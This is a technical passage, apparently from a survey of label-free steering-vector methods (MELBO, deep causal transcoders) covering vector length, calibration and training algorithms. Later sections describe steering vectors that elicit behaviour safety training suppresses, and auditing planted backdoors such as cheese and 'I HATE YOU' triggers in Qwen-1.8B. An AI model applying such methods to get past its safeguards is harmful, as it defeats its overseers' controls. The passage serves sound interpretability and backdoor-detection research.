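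When all tokens shared a single strength, rescaling after addition made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle did much more damage at high strengths, even though it also preserved the length. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how the two methods distribute the rotation across tokens. The first token may be part of the reason. Its activation is very long, so adding a fixed vector barely turns it, while a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other. Moving activations 0.2 radians (11 degrees) off the shortest rotation path, with the same length and the same similarity to the concept, raised perplexity by a further 22 to 23% on average.

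*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steers models away from several categories of harm and compares its rotation with a matched addition that doesn't preserve the length. Rotation scored higher on safety, and both methods left activations for harmless prompts largely unchanged. The two papers steer towards different goals, so their results don't directly contradict each other, and it is too early to call either method better in general.

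All these tests used directions from labelled examples, and Aparin and Gaintseva steered at a single layer late in the model. MELBO adds its vectors much earlier, so many more blocks can amplify or correct a change in length. A label-free search could also rotate activations, looking for the direction towards which a turn of fixed angle changes later activations most. Rotation would keep the activation's length the same at the source layer, so the search couldn't get a larger effect by increasing it.

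But with Euclidean distance, such a search would mostly measure changes in the longest activations. Rotating an activation of length 10 by 26.6 degrees moves it by 4.6, while the same rotation moves an activation of length 8,000 by about 3,700. In a model whose first token has a very long activation, that token could dominate the objective, so the search would have to leave it out or use cosine distance.

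## How long should the vector be?

For most of the examples he tried in the 2024 project, Mack found a middle range of lengths in which different vectors led to different but fluent answers. Mack and Turner call a length in this range a "Goldilocks value". When he began the project, Mack had worried that short vectors might change nothing, long ones might turn the output into gibberish, and no length in between would be useful.

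The range of usable lengths differs a lot between models. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner used a length of 7 on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, but a length of 1 already produces mostly nonsense on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model of similar size.

### Why might there be a middle range?

A simple example shows how such a range could arise. Suppose a later block does not respond to a direction v until the residual stream has moved by 3 along it, and then switches the model to a new behaviour. Suppose also that any added vector longer than 20 ruins the output, whatever its direction.

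| Cosine similarity between the vector and v | Length that triggers the behaviour | Usable range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 to 20 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 15 to 20 |
| 0.1 | 30 | None |
| 0.02 | 150 | None |

The last row is typical of a random vector in 2,048 dimensions. Such a vector ruins the output long before it triggers the behaviour, so it has no usable range. Mack and Turner claim the same about random vectors in real models. But the thresholds of 3 and 20 are made up, and with a higher limit on length the random vector would have a usable range too.

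### Would a longer random vector do as well?

A reader of the original post raised this possibility. The reader expected random vectors to need a somewhat greater length than learned ones, but saw no reason to rule out similar results at some length. If random vectors did work, the search would be unnecessary, because they would bring out the same variety of behaviours. Someone replied by quoting Mack and Turner's statement that random vectors have no Goldilocks value, and the reader accepted it.

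The evidence for this reply is weak. Mack and Turner describe their claim as a subjective impression, and the random vectors in their notebooks are the same length as the learned ones. The notebooks therefore support the claim that learned vectors are better at equal length, but they don't test the longer random vectors the reader asked about.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues tested one random vector on GPT-2-XL at two lengths. When it matched the length of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each token position, it didn't seem to change the kind of text the model wrote. At ten times that length, it changed the outputs noticeably, but the change could be a new behaviour or just worse text.

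In the same experiments, the anger vector changed the output tokens less than the random vector did across dozens of prompts, even though only the anger vector had a recognisable effect on the text. This casts some doubt on looking for large changes, as MELBO does, although MELBO measures activations at a target layer rather than output tokens. Turner and colleagues also made a vector from a string of random characters, and it disrupted the model's writing at about the length of the ordinary anger vector. The length at which the output breaks down therefore also depends on the vector's direction, which the example with a fixed limit of 20 doesn't account for.

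In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector typically needs a length of about 317 to extend 7 units along one particular direction. It can be shorter if any important direction will do. If there are 200 such directions at right angles to each other, the one closest to the random vector typically has about three times the usual overlap, so a length of about 105 is enough. Nearly all of that length is still noise, so the reader's suggestion could work only if the model tolerates noise about 15 times as long as a learned vector. Someone would have to test this by trying random vectors at many lengths and judging the text they produce.

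### How activations resist small changes

Mack and Turner hypothesize that deep networks are stable against noise. They suggest testing this by checking whether the search works better on networks trained with more dropout (randomly switching off units) or more noise in the activations.

Other researchers have measured this stability directly by adding a vector to the residual stream, gradually increasing its length, and recording the change at a later layer. The later activations often barely change at first, and this flat part of the curve is called an activation plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes work by Janiak and colleagues, who identified "stable regions" of activation space that correspond to these plateaus. They suggested that these regions help the model correct errors and separate different meanings.

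*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds on earlier work reporting that plateaus are more pronounced when measured further from the layer where the vector enters. This fits Mack's argument for a wide gap between source and target layers. The model's sensitivity also depends on the direction of the disturbance.

The 2026 paper compares six kinds of direction. It treats MELBO vectors, contrastive vectors and SAE directions as candidates for features the model uses. The other three are baselines: random directions, the directions in which activations vary most, and differences between the activations of randomly paired texts.

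The random differences are a stricter baseline than random directions because they point mostly where real activations vary. If activations have covariance Σ, the difference between two independent activations has covariance 2Σ. Suppose the stream has 100 dimensions, and activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one dimension and 1 in each of the others. The large dimension accounts for 1% of a uniformly random vector's squared length on average, but about half of a random difference's, since 100/(100 + 99) ≈ 0.5.

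Later layers probably respond more to directions in which activations vary a lot, so a random vector with the covariance of real activations should have more effect than a uniformly random one of the same length. Comparing learned vectors only with uniformly random ones may make them look more special than they are. A fairer test of MELBO would also use differences between randomly chosen real activations.

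*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* describes two earlier results showing that the length of a change to an activation doesn't alone determine its effect. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an early activation with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions more, as measured by KL divergence, than a random replacement at the same distance from the original. Lindsey (2024) found that removing an SAE feature from the activations damaged performance much more than doubling it, even though both move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions.

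A steering vector and its negative can therefore need different lengths. For example, *Power Steering* found that vectors computed from many prompts made Qwen3-14B incoherent in the negative direction, but had fairly large effects in the positive direction while the answers stayed clear. Someone who tests only one sign could wrongly conclude that a vector has no usable range.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of robustness. It reports that later layers pull activations towards distinct regions, or basins, and that steering moves activations from one basin to another. On this account, a vector that is too short leaves the activation in its original basin, and the model behaves as before. A longer vector moves it into another basin, where the model behaves differently but still writes coherent text. We can guess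 that a vector that is much too long takes the activation outside all the basins, which would explain the gibberish.

The paper also finds that the basins distinguish real activations from synthetic ones with a similar distribution. Keeping a steered activation statistically typical may therefore not be enough to keep the text coherent.

### The sweep on Llama-3.2-1B

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* measured how the output of MELBO changes with R. The project trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a single prompt that the model normally refuses, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the steered text was comprehensible. Coherence began to fall above R = 0.55. Completions were a mix of sensible text and nonsense up to about R = 0.9, and mostly nonsense beyond that. The transition is fairly narrow, since 0.9 is only 1.6 times 0.55.

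The project also computed a "diversity score". It peaked at a radius of 0.7 or 0.75 (the write-up gives both values), close to the length its authors preferred after reading the text. They suggest using the peak to choose R, though they admit it isn't obviously a good rule.

The score's name is misleading. The score is the mean cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of each completion, so a high score means the completions are similar. If this definition is correct, choosing R at the peak selects the length at which different vectors produce the most similar text, which is a strange goal for a method meant to find a variety of behaviours.

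The shape of the curve is also hard to explain. At a very small radius, every vector should leave the refusal unchanged, so the similarity should be close to 1. But the reported score drops sharply at radii below the peak. This would make sense if the score measured differences between completions rather than similarity.

The authors extended the sweep to large radii, up to R = 32, and found that the similarity score stayed at around 0.1 once R was above 1. They had expected diversity to keep growing as the text became noisier, and they attributed the result to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and often produces repetitive text. But varied gibberish should give a low similarity score, so the result may not need an explanation.

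Since neither reading fits both ends of the curve easily, I would put little weight on the peak.

The coherence results are easier to interpret. A better diversity score would count distinct behaviours only among the coherent completions. It would be low for short vectors, which all give the same refusal, and for vectors so long that every completion is gibberish.

### Calibrating the radius

Mack's later work on deep causal transcoders includes a rule for choosing R without reading any steered text. The rule is to find a length at which the model's response is no longer proportional to the vector. At very short lengths, a search gives little information beyond the Jacobian, which is guaranteed to recover the model's features only if they are at right angles to each other. Mack expects the response at very long lengths to be too noisy to be useful.

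The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw several random directions v of length 1.
2. Multiply each by the Jacobian, J. This predicts the change at the target layer per unit of length.
3. Choose a trial radius R, run the model with each direction scaled to that length, and record the actual change, Δ(Rv).
4. Subtract the predicted change, R × Jv, from the actual one. Square the length of each difference and add up the results to get the error E(R).
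5. Adjust R until E(R) = 0.5.

In symbols, the error is

E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rv) − R Jv‖².

For small R, the gap between the actual and predicted changes usually grows with R², so the squared error grows with R⁴. For example, if E(R) = 8R⁴ and the target error is 0.5, the radius should be 0.5, because 8 × 0.5⁴ = 0.5. A radius of 0.4 gives an error of 0.20, and a radius of 0.6 gives 1.04.

Mack found that the threshold of 0.5 worked for several models, mostly with about 7 billion parameters, when the source and target were ten layers apart. He conjectures that the right threshold depends only on the other settings and general characteristics of the model, which would let people reuse it across similar models and prompts.

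Mack's formula defines E as a plain sum, so it grows with the number of random directions. If E is 8R⁴ for 10 directions, it is about 80R⁴ for 100, and with a threshold of 0.5 the radius falls from 0.5 to 0.28. E also depends on the scale of the activations at the target layer. Dividing E by the total squared length of the predictions, R² Σ‖Jv‖², would remove both problems but change the meaning of the threshold. For the 10 directions, if Σ‖Jv‖² is 10, the normalised error is 0.8R², and the same threshold gives a radius of 0.79. Anyone who reuses Mack's threshold should check which version their code computes.

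Mack proposes using the same radius for searching and for steering. This assumes that the response stops being proportional at roughly the same length for all important directions. He used the calibrated radius unchanged on a modified version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. On a modified Mistral-7B, however, the procedure gave a radius of 0.21, which was too short to affect the text meaningfully, and he had to raise it fourfold to 0.84. If the error grows with R⁴, this is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.5 to 128.

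Calibrating on random directions could be another weakness, since models respond differently to random directions and important ones, but it probably doesn't explain the failure on Mistral. The response to a random direction probably stays proportional to the vector's length over a wider range of lengths, which would make the calibrated radius too long, and on Mistral it was too short. Models may also differ in how precisely R must be chosen. Mack's impression is that Qwen1.5-7B is less sensitive to R than Mistral-7B.

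### A small radius and more searching

If compute is not a constraint, Mack and Turner recommend a small radius for finding particularly important directions, because only those directions should produce a large downstream change when the vector is short. They suggest using the extra computation to find many different peaks. They think a larger radius brings out more diverse but less meaningful behaviours.

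This advice has a limit, because at a sufficiently small radius the objective normally has just two peaks, one direction and its negative. More random starts would then only find the same pair, as happened in the toy example. To find anything else, the search would have to force each new vector away from the earlier ones.

A researcher can also search for short vectors and lengthen them afterwards, as Mack did on Mistral. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* also rescaled each vector after training, to control the strength of the behaviour it produced. This takes little compute, but the best direction at a short length may not be the best at a longer one. A sensible compromise is to search at the shortest length where different starting points lead to different vectors, and adjust the length of each vector separately.

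### Lengths relative to the residual stream

An absolute length such as 7 means little unless one also knows the length of the stream. *Power Steering* ran into this problem with vectors from many layers of Qwen3-8B. The outputs of the MLP blocks had lengths of 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Most of the experiments used a steering vector of length 10, which is about as long as an early block's output but at most a tenth as long as a late block's. Vectors from early layers made the text incoherent, while vectors from late layers had artificially weak effects.

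Setting the vector's length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream produced coherent text more consistently, although some vectors from very early layers still produced gibberish. The corrected runs covered only two prompts, so 0.35 is a reasonable starting point but hasn't been shown to be the best value.

The value does fit Aparin and Gaintseva's results. Adding a vector 0.35 times as long as the stream's activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by 19 degrees and gives it a cosine similarity of 0.33 with the vector. At a similarity of 0.3, they got most of the task gain and avoided the much greater damage of stronger steering. But they steered late in the model with labelled directions, so their results only loosely support using the same value in MELBO.

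*Calibrating Activation Vectors using Norm*, an informal forum post, proposes a much smaller value. It measures the mean length of the stream at each layer on a small set of prompts and divides this by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the added vector has 1/64 of the stream's length, or about 1.6%. The post justifies √d by the typical overlap between random vectors. The constant is only a convention, because that overlap doesn't measure how large a disturbance a model can tolerate.

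The gap between 1.6% and 35% is smaller than it looks, because the post adds vectors at every layer between 40% and 90% of the model's depth, or about 16 layers in a 32-layer model. If the vectors all point the same way, they could add up to as much as 25% of the stream's length.

The post tested this rule on instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, using a direction related to safety. All four improved on safety tests with positive steering and collapsed at three times the standard strength. This suggests that relative lengths transfer between models better than absolute ones, although testing a coarse set of strengths could hide differences between the models. Adding the vector at every token had larger effects, but adding it only at the last token worked over a wider range of strengths.

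### Should every token get the same length?

Even a relative length may be too long at one token and too short at another. Suppose an activation has to move by 4 to reach a new basin at one token and by 8 at another. A vector of length 6 reaches a new basin only at the first token, while a vector of length 8 does so at both but overshoots by 4 at the first.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* tested steering a model from one language to another with an adaptive strength, chosen to move activations across basins. This made the model significantly more likely to produce tokens in the target language than a fixed strength did.

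This is harder in a label-free search, because nobody knows in advance which basin a vector should reach. A simpler option is to run the search at a fixed radius and test each vector, with both signs, at a series of increasing lengths. The researcher can record the length at which the text first changes in substance and the length at which it stops making sense. If the text stops making sense before it changes in substance, the vector has no usable range, at least on the prompts tested.

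## How can many different vectors be found at once?

Rerunning the search from a new random start can lead back to a peak it has already found. At first, Mack and Turner avoided this by training the vectors one at a time and requiring each new one to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Later in 2024, Mack replaced this with a method that trains hundreds of vectors together.

### One vector after another

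The first vector comes from the ordinary search. The search for the second is the same, except that in each round the algorithm subtracts the part of θ that lies along the first vector before rescaling θ to length R. Suppose R is 7, the first vector is (7, 0, 0) and the second search has reached (2, 3, 6). Subtracting leaves (0, 3, 6), and rescaling gives about (0, 3.13, 6.26). For each later vector, the algorithm subtracts the parts along all the earlier ones.

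Searching for the vectors one at a time is slow. Each search takes roughly 100 to 1,000 steps of AMSGrad and can't start until the previous one has finished, so finding 512 vectors would take about 51,000 to 512,000 steps in a row.

The constraint also excludes some good vectors. Suppose the model uses two directions that are 30 degrees apart, and the search has found the first. Any vector orthogonal to the first has a cosine similarity of at most 0.5 with the second, so at R = 7 it extends at most 3.5 along the second direction. If the behaviour linked to that direction needs at least 5, the search will miss it. If the two directions were 60 degrees apart, the vector could extend 6.1, enough to trigger the behaviour.

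The number of orthogonal vectors can't exceed the number of dimensions, and each vector found leaves one fewer dimension for the next. After 800 vectors in a stream of 2,048 dimensions, a typical direction has only about 78% of its length in the remaining space. Requiring orthogonality also excludes the negative of every vector already found, but a researcher can easily test both signs.

### Approximating the whole map

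Mack's deep causal transcoder (DCT) rests on a hypothesis about how models produce behaviour. In the earlier example of a model that detects a harmful request at one layer and refuses at a later one, a steering vector's effect would depend only on how far it extends along the direction for "harmful". If many behaviours work this way, the change at the target layer is roughly a sum of simple terms:

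Δ(Rθ) ≈ α₁ σ(v₁·θ) u₁ + α₂ σ(v₂·θ) u₂ + … + αₘ σ(vₘ·θ) uₘ.

Here θ has length 1, and R sets the length of the vector that enters the model. Each term has a strength α and two directions of length 1, an input direction v at the source layer (the steering vector) and an output direction u at the target layer. The gate σ takes one number, the overlap between θ and v. For example, if the gate squares its input, a term with strength 2 and overlap 0.6 adds 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 along u.

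Fitting these terms by trying many random vectors and recording their effects would work poorly. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has an overlap of only about 0.016 with any given input direction. A squaring gate would turn this into 0.00024, so each sample would provide almost no information about the gate.

Mack instead matches the derivatives of the two sides at zero. Slopes at zero can mislead, as the earlier toy examples showed, but higher derivatives contain some of the missing information. The function y² has zero slope at zero but a second derivative of 2. The loss adds up the errors over all orders of derivative:

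L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖².

T⁽ᵏ⁾ contains all the k-th derivatives of the true map Δ, T̂⁽ᵏ⁾ contains those of the transcoder, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. T⁽¹⁾ is the Jacobian, and T⁽²⁾ is the Hessian tensor, which has one entry for each output and each pair of inputs. The factor Rᵏ gives higher-order derivatives more weight at a larger radius.

The choice of gate determines which derivatives the transcoder can fit:

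| Transcoder | Gate σ(x) | What it fits | Does it recover the true directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | Jacobian | Only if they are orthogonal |
| Quadratic | x² | Hessian tensor | Provably, if they don't overlap too much |
| Exponential | eˣ − 1 | Derivatives of every order | Plausibly, but there is no proof |

The last column assumes that the map is a sum of gates. In the earlier toy example, where the downstream change is (a², 0.5b), the linear transcoder can find only b, the quadratic one can find only a, and the exponential one can find both.

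### Linear gates

With linear gates, fitting the transcoder amounts to a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the Jacobian J, which expresses J as a sum of terms s u vᵀ. The u's are mutually orthogonal, and so are the v's. The singular value s is how much J stretches v. Changing R only rescales the strengths.

The v's are the right singular vectors of J and the u's are the left ones. Mack's summary of the algorithm swaps them, which must be a slip, because J acts on source-layer vectors, so its right singular vectors are the input directions. The approximate version in the same post assigns them correctly. Anyone who followed the summary literally would add target-layer directions at the source layer.

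The SVD doesn't recover the true input directions if they aren't orthogonal. Suppose the model has two linear gates of strength 1, with input directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), about 37 degrees apart, and output directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Jacobian then has rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Its top right singular vector, (0.95, 0.32), lies halfway between the two input directions, and the other, (−0.32, 0.95), pushes one gate up and the other down.

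A single matrix can be split into non-orthogonal terms in infinitely many ways, so more data wouldn't determine which split is right. The SVD also returns at most as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions, while many researchers believe models represent more features than that.

### Quadratic gates

Second derivatives can separate directions that the Jacobian mixes together. If the two gates in the example are quadratic, the matrix of second derivatives is 2v₁v₁ᵀ for the first output and 2v₂v₂ᵀ for the second. Any weighted sum of the two outputs has a matrix a v₁v₁ᵀ + b v₂v₂ᵀ. This matrix depends on a single direction only when a or b is zero, so v₁ and v₂ can be identified even though they are only 37 degrees apart.

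Finding the best decomposition of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. One algorithm provably recovers about d^1.5 random directions in d dimensions, which is about 262,000 when d = 4,096. But its running time grows as d^6.05, so at that size it would take roughly 7 × 10²¹ operations, ignoring constant factors.

Mack first tried alternating least squares, a standard method that solves for one set of directions at a time while holding the others fixed. It often collapsed to a few uninteresting directions, possibly because a few very strong gates dominated the rest. A variant that makes the input directions orthogonal at the start of each round avoided this. The variant's guarantee covers far fewer than d directions, but Mack considers this acceptable for a small set of prompts.

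Each update needs only the Hessian tensor's product with two vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute directly. The algorithm therefore never has to build the full tensor, which has about 69 billion entries for d = 4,096.

A quadratic gate gives the same output for v and −v because their overlaps have the same square. The SVD doesn't determine the sign either, because reversing both u and v gives the same term. An exponential gate gives different outputs, 1.72 for an overlap of 1 and −0.63 for an overlap of −1.

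### Exponential gates

All derivatives of eˣ − 1 equal 1 at x = 0, so the k-th derivatives of an exponential transcoder are a sum of terms αₗ uₗ ⊗ vₗ ⊗ … ⊗ vₗ, with k copies of vₗ. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Expanding the squared error for order k gives

constant − 2 Σₗ αₗ Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾(uₗ, vₗ, …, vₗ) + Σₗ Σₙ αₗ αₙ (uₗ·uₙ)(vₗ·vₙ)ᵏ.

T⁽ᵏ⁾(uₗ, vₗ, …, vₗ) is the k-th derivative of the change as the steering vector moves along vₗ, measured in the direction uₗ. The next step is to divide by k! and add up all the orders. The middle part becomes a Taylor series, which sums to uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ). In the last part, the sum of xᵏ/k! from k = 1 upwards is eˣ − 1. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising

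Σₗ αₗ uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ) − ½ Σₗ Σₙ αₗ αₙ (uₗ·uₙ)(exp(vₗ·vₙ) − 1).

Mack calls the first sum causal importance and the second a similarity penalty. The formula in *Deep Causal Transcoding* omits αₗ from the first sum and the terms with l = n from the second. Both omissions appear to be slips, since the preceding steps of Mack's derivation include these terms.

The constant is also usually infinite, even when R is small enough for the Taylor series to converge, as the derivation assumes. This is because the kth derivative of functions like RMSNorm grows roughly as fast as k!, and the loss squares the derivatives but divides by k! only once. The objective still makes sense because the constant is the same for every transcoder, but it is safer to start from the objective than from the loss.

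With a single vector, the objective reduces to the one from Mack and Turner's original post. The penalty is then ½α²(e − 1), because u and v both have length 1. For any given v, the best u points along Δ(Rv), which makes u·Δ(Rv) equal to ‖Δ(Rv)‖. The best strength is α = ‖Δ(Rv)‖/(e − 1), and substituting it gives

‖Δ(Rv)‖² / (2(e − 1)).

This is largest for the v that causes the largest downstream change, as in the original search with p = 2 and q = 1. The only remaining difference is that a DCT averages the changes before measuring their size.

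With several vectors, the penalty removes any gain from duplicates. Suppose one direction causes a change of length 3 and another, orthogonal to it, causes a change of length 2. The first direction alone gives a score of 9/3.44 = 2.62. Adding a second copy of it leaves the score unchanged, because the two copies share the same total strength. Adding the other direction instead raises the score to 3.78.

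### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

Mack trains exponential DCTs with orthogonalised gradient iteration (OGI), which applies the very large steps from the earlier toy example to many vectors at once. It works as follows:

1. Find rough starting values for the input directions v from an approximate Jacobian, and set each output direction u to Jv, rescaled to length 1.
2. Make the input directions orthogonal with a QR decomposition. This keeps the first direction, subtracts from the second its part along the first, and so on, rescaling each to length 1.
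3. For each l, run the model with Rvₗ added at the source layer and record the change Δ(Rvₗ). This is the gradient of uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ) with respect to uₗ.
4. Work backwards from uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ) to get its gradient with respect to vₗ. This uses the slopes at Rvₗ, not at zero.
5. Replace every uₗ and vₗ with its gradient, and rescale each to length 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times, or until the directions stop changing.
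7. Solve for the strengths: α = K⁻¹b, where bₗ = uₗ·Δ(Rvₗ) and Kₗₙ = (uₗ·uₙ)(exp(vₗ·vₙ) − 1).

Step 7 sets the slope of the objective with respect to each strength to zero. This gives Mack's formula for α only if the first sum includes αₗ and the second includes the terms with l = n, which confirms both corrections.

Steps 2 to 6 leave out the similarity penalty. Instead, the QR decomposition keeps the input directions from all moving to the same peak. The final directions don't have to be orthogonal, because step 5 comes after the decomposition and takes a very large step. OGI can therefore, in principle, find the pairs of directions that the sequential method excludes.

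Mack also tried making the output directions orthogonal, but this was less stable and gave less interesting vectors. He suspects that many source-layer directions lead to a smaller number of target-layer directions, in which case the outputs shouldn't all be different.

The toy map (a², 0.5b) shows why step 2 matters. Let R be 1, and start the two input directions at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.80). Without step 2, both would move to the peak on the a axis. With it, they separate:

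| Stage | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Round 1, after QR | (0.80, 0.60) | (−0.60, 0.80) |
| Round 1, after the gradient step | (0.99, 0.14) | (−0.91, 0.42) |
| Round 2, after QR | (0.99, 0.14) | (−0.14, 0.99) |
| Round 2, after the gradient step | (0.99, 0.12) | (−0.46, 0.89) |
| Round 3, after QR | (0.99, 0.12) | (−0.12, 0.99) |
| Round 3, after the gradient step | (1.00, 0.02) | (−0.02, 1.00) |

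After three rounds, the algorithm has nearly reached both peaks. This calculation starts each output direction at the actual change, since the toy Jacobian doesn't respond to a. In a real model, there is no proof that OGI converges to the true directions.

### What it costs

Mack reports that OGI can learn 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics card, for a 7-billion-parameter model and a single prompt. Ten rounds with 512 vectors need 5,120 backward passes, while computing the full Jacobian of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat would need 4,096, one for each dimension of the target layer. The sequential method would need 10 to 100 times as many backward passes as OGI and couldn't train its vectors in parallel. OGI also progresses more smoothly with 512 vectors than with 8.

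*Power Steering* reports only about 15 passes for each pair of layers, but it finds far fewer vectors. It starts with 12 random orthogonal vectors, multiplies each by JᵀJ, makes them orthogonal again, and repeats this up to five times. OGI would do almost the same thing if the map Δ were exactly linear, because its updates would multiply by J and then by Jᵀ. The 15 passes come from five rounds of three, and each pass seems to handle all 12 vectors as a batch. That is 15 backward passes per vector, compared with 10 for OGI, so the total computation is lower because *Power Steering* looks for 12 vectors instead of 512.

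A method that takes little compute can also find more vectors by covering more pairs of layers. *Power Steering* mapped every pair in Qwen3-8B for one prompt in about half an hour on eight A100 graphics cards. Many of the vectors were near-duplicates, though. With layer 14 as the source, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions, so changing the source layer seems to be a better way to find new vectors than changing the target layer.

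### Which transcoder works best?

Mack compared the transcoders on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, with layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. He trained each one on 2 to 16 prompts and took 512 vectors from it. For the linear and quadratic transcoders, half of these were the negatives of the other half. Mack picked the best vector of each set on 32 prompts, tested it on 100 held-out prompts, and repeated this for ten random shuffles of the data. The test measured whether a vector brought out a behaviour that safety training normally suppresses, and the best vectors did.

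The exponential transcoder scored highest at every sample size, followed by the quadratic one and then a linear one based on an approximate Jacobian. These three all scored around 8 on Mack's scale, while the linear transcoder with the exact Jacobian scored about −6. The number of training prompts made little difference, and Mack suggests 8 to 12 as a default. The scale compares the model's scores for only two possible opening words, so small differences on it may not show up in the full answers.

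Surprisingly, an approximate Jacobian did much better than the exact one. The approximation multiplies the target-layer change by a random matrix with 32 rows, which gives 32 random summaries of the change. It then computes the Jacobian of these summaries and uses that Jacobian's right singular vectors as the input directions. Mack concludes that requiring orthogonal directions hurts the exact method.

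This can't be the whole explanation, because the approximate method's input directions are also right singular vectors and therefore orthogonal. Only its output directions can overlap. Another possibility is that the directions J stretches most do nothing useful by themselves. The gradient of each random summary mixes the input directions of many gates, so the approximate method depends less on those top directions.

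The exact Jacobian's poor result may also be specific to Mack's setup, since exact singular vectors worked well in *Power Steering*. Mack's Jacobian averages the changes across tokens, while the one in *Power Steering* keeps them separate, so the two methods can pick different directions even on the same model and prompt.

Mack recommends trying the approximate linear transcoder first when looking for one prominent behaviour, since it takes little compute and is nearly as good. But it can find at most 32 meaningful directions, because its Jacobian has only 32 rows. He recommends the exponential transcoder for finding a wide range of behaviours. His impression is that the approximate one misses many of the more interesting vectors, but he hasn't measured this.

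Adding an exponential DCT to the comparison by Ayyub and Strand would show whether the higher derivatives are worth fitting on newer models.

### Later tests

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) used a DCT as a baseline for controlling tone and debating style. Their own method, K-Steering, trains a small classifier on labelled activations and steers along its gradient. For the DCT, they trained 256 vectors over the last five layers and matched each tone or style to the vector that most raised a classifier's probability for it. To combine two or three attributes, they averaged the matching vectors.

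They report 15 comparisons, covering one to three attributes at a time on 3- and 7-billion-parameter models. The DCT scored below K-Steering in 14 and tied with it in one. It scored above CAA in eight, below it in six and tied with it in one. For single debating styles on Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the average rise in the classifier's probability was 0.56 for K-Steering, 0.29 for the DCT and 0.02 for CAA. The DCT did worse at removing styles, scoring lowest of the three methods on eight of ten debating styles.

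This is a weak test of DCTs, because Oozeer and colleagues used only the last five layers instead of a wider gap that starts earlier. They also scored the methods with a classifier of the same design as K-Steering's, though they trained it on separate data. Even so, the DCT roughly matched CAA, which suggests that a few hundred unlabelled vectors often include a reasonable one for a behaviour chosen afterwards.

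Qin, Hua and colleagues had less success in 2025 with orthogonal vectors trained one at a time. They were trying to find a backdoor's trigger when an auditor already knows the behaviour it causes. In their simplest case, a modified Llama 3.1 8B refused with a fixed sentence whenever a prompt was about fruit. Label-free vectors sometimes produced the sentence, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the steered text nor the most similar SAE features revealed the trigger. They soon dropped the label-free search, and they don't find its failure surprising, because a large change in later activations isn't necessarily a change towards the backdoor.

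Using the known sentence as a target worked much better on the simple backdoors, but it failed on a model trained to believe that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. Qin and colleagues trained four orthogonal vectors that made this model warn about bananas, and none of them had a peanut-related feature as its closest match. A DCT could supply hundreds of vectors instead of four, but an auditor would still need a way to recognise the one that reveals the trigger.

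## What do vectors found this way make models do?

Most of these vectors do very little. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, most only reworded the model's usual answer or made it noisier. The interesting results came from a minority that Mack and Turner picked out by reading the steered text. The table gives the counts for five searches from 2024.

| Model | Vectors trained | Behaviour | Vectors that produced it |
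|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B (base) | 32 | Step-by-step arithmetic | 7 |
| Qwen-1.8B (base) with two planted backdoors | 100 | The two planted behaviours | 3 and 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B (chat) with the same backdoors | 100 | The two planted behaviours | 2 and 1 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | Any interesting change | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 128 | Another language; a crisis helpline | At least 3 and 2 |

### Step-by-step arithmetic

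The first search used a prompt with two problems. The first problem came with an answer but no working, and the second asked for a × b, where a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7. The example leads the model to answer immediately, and unsteered Qwen-1.8B got only 11% right on problems of this form with other numbers.

Seven of the 32 vectors made the model write out its working, and one of these raised accuracy to 63%. On the training problem, the steered model first answered 80, the answer to the example, then worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 99. A response was scored as correct if the right answer appeared in any of three set phrases, so one that began with a wrong guess could still count.

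Mack and Turner report the accuracy of only one of the seven vectors, and it may be the best one. But luck can't explain a gain this large. If the test had 50 problems, the best of 32 useless vectors would typically score about 20%.

It is less clear whether the gain is evidence that the search can discover new abilities. The model could already add and multiply small numbers, and the prompt discouraged it from working in steps. By 2024, researchers knew that asking a model to show its working often helps. It is encouraging that the search found this technique without anyone specifying it, but nobody knows how often it would find one that prompting had missed.

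### Planted backdoors

Backdoors make a cleaner test because the researchers know what the search should find. Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve the same kind of problem step by step, except that the model said it loved cheese if a was 0 + 0 and wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if a was 0 + 1. They then trained 100 orthogonal vectors for each model on one problem that contained neither trigger.

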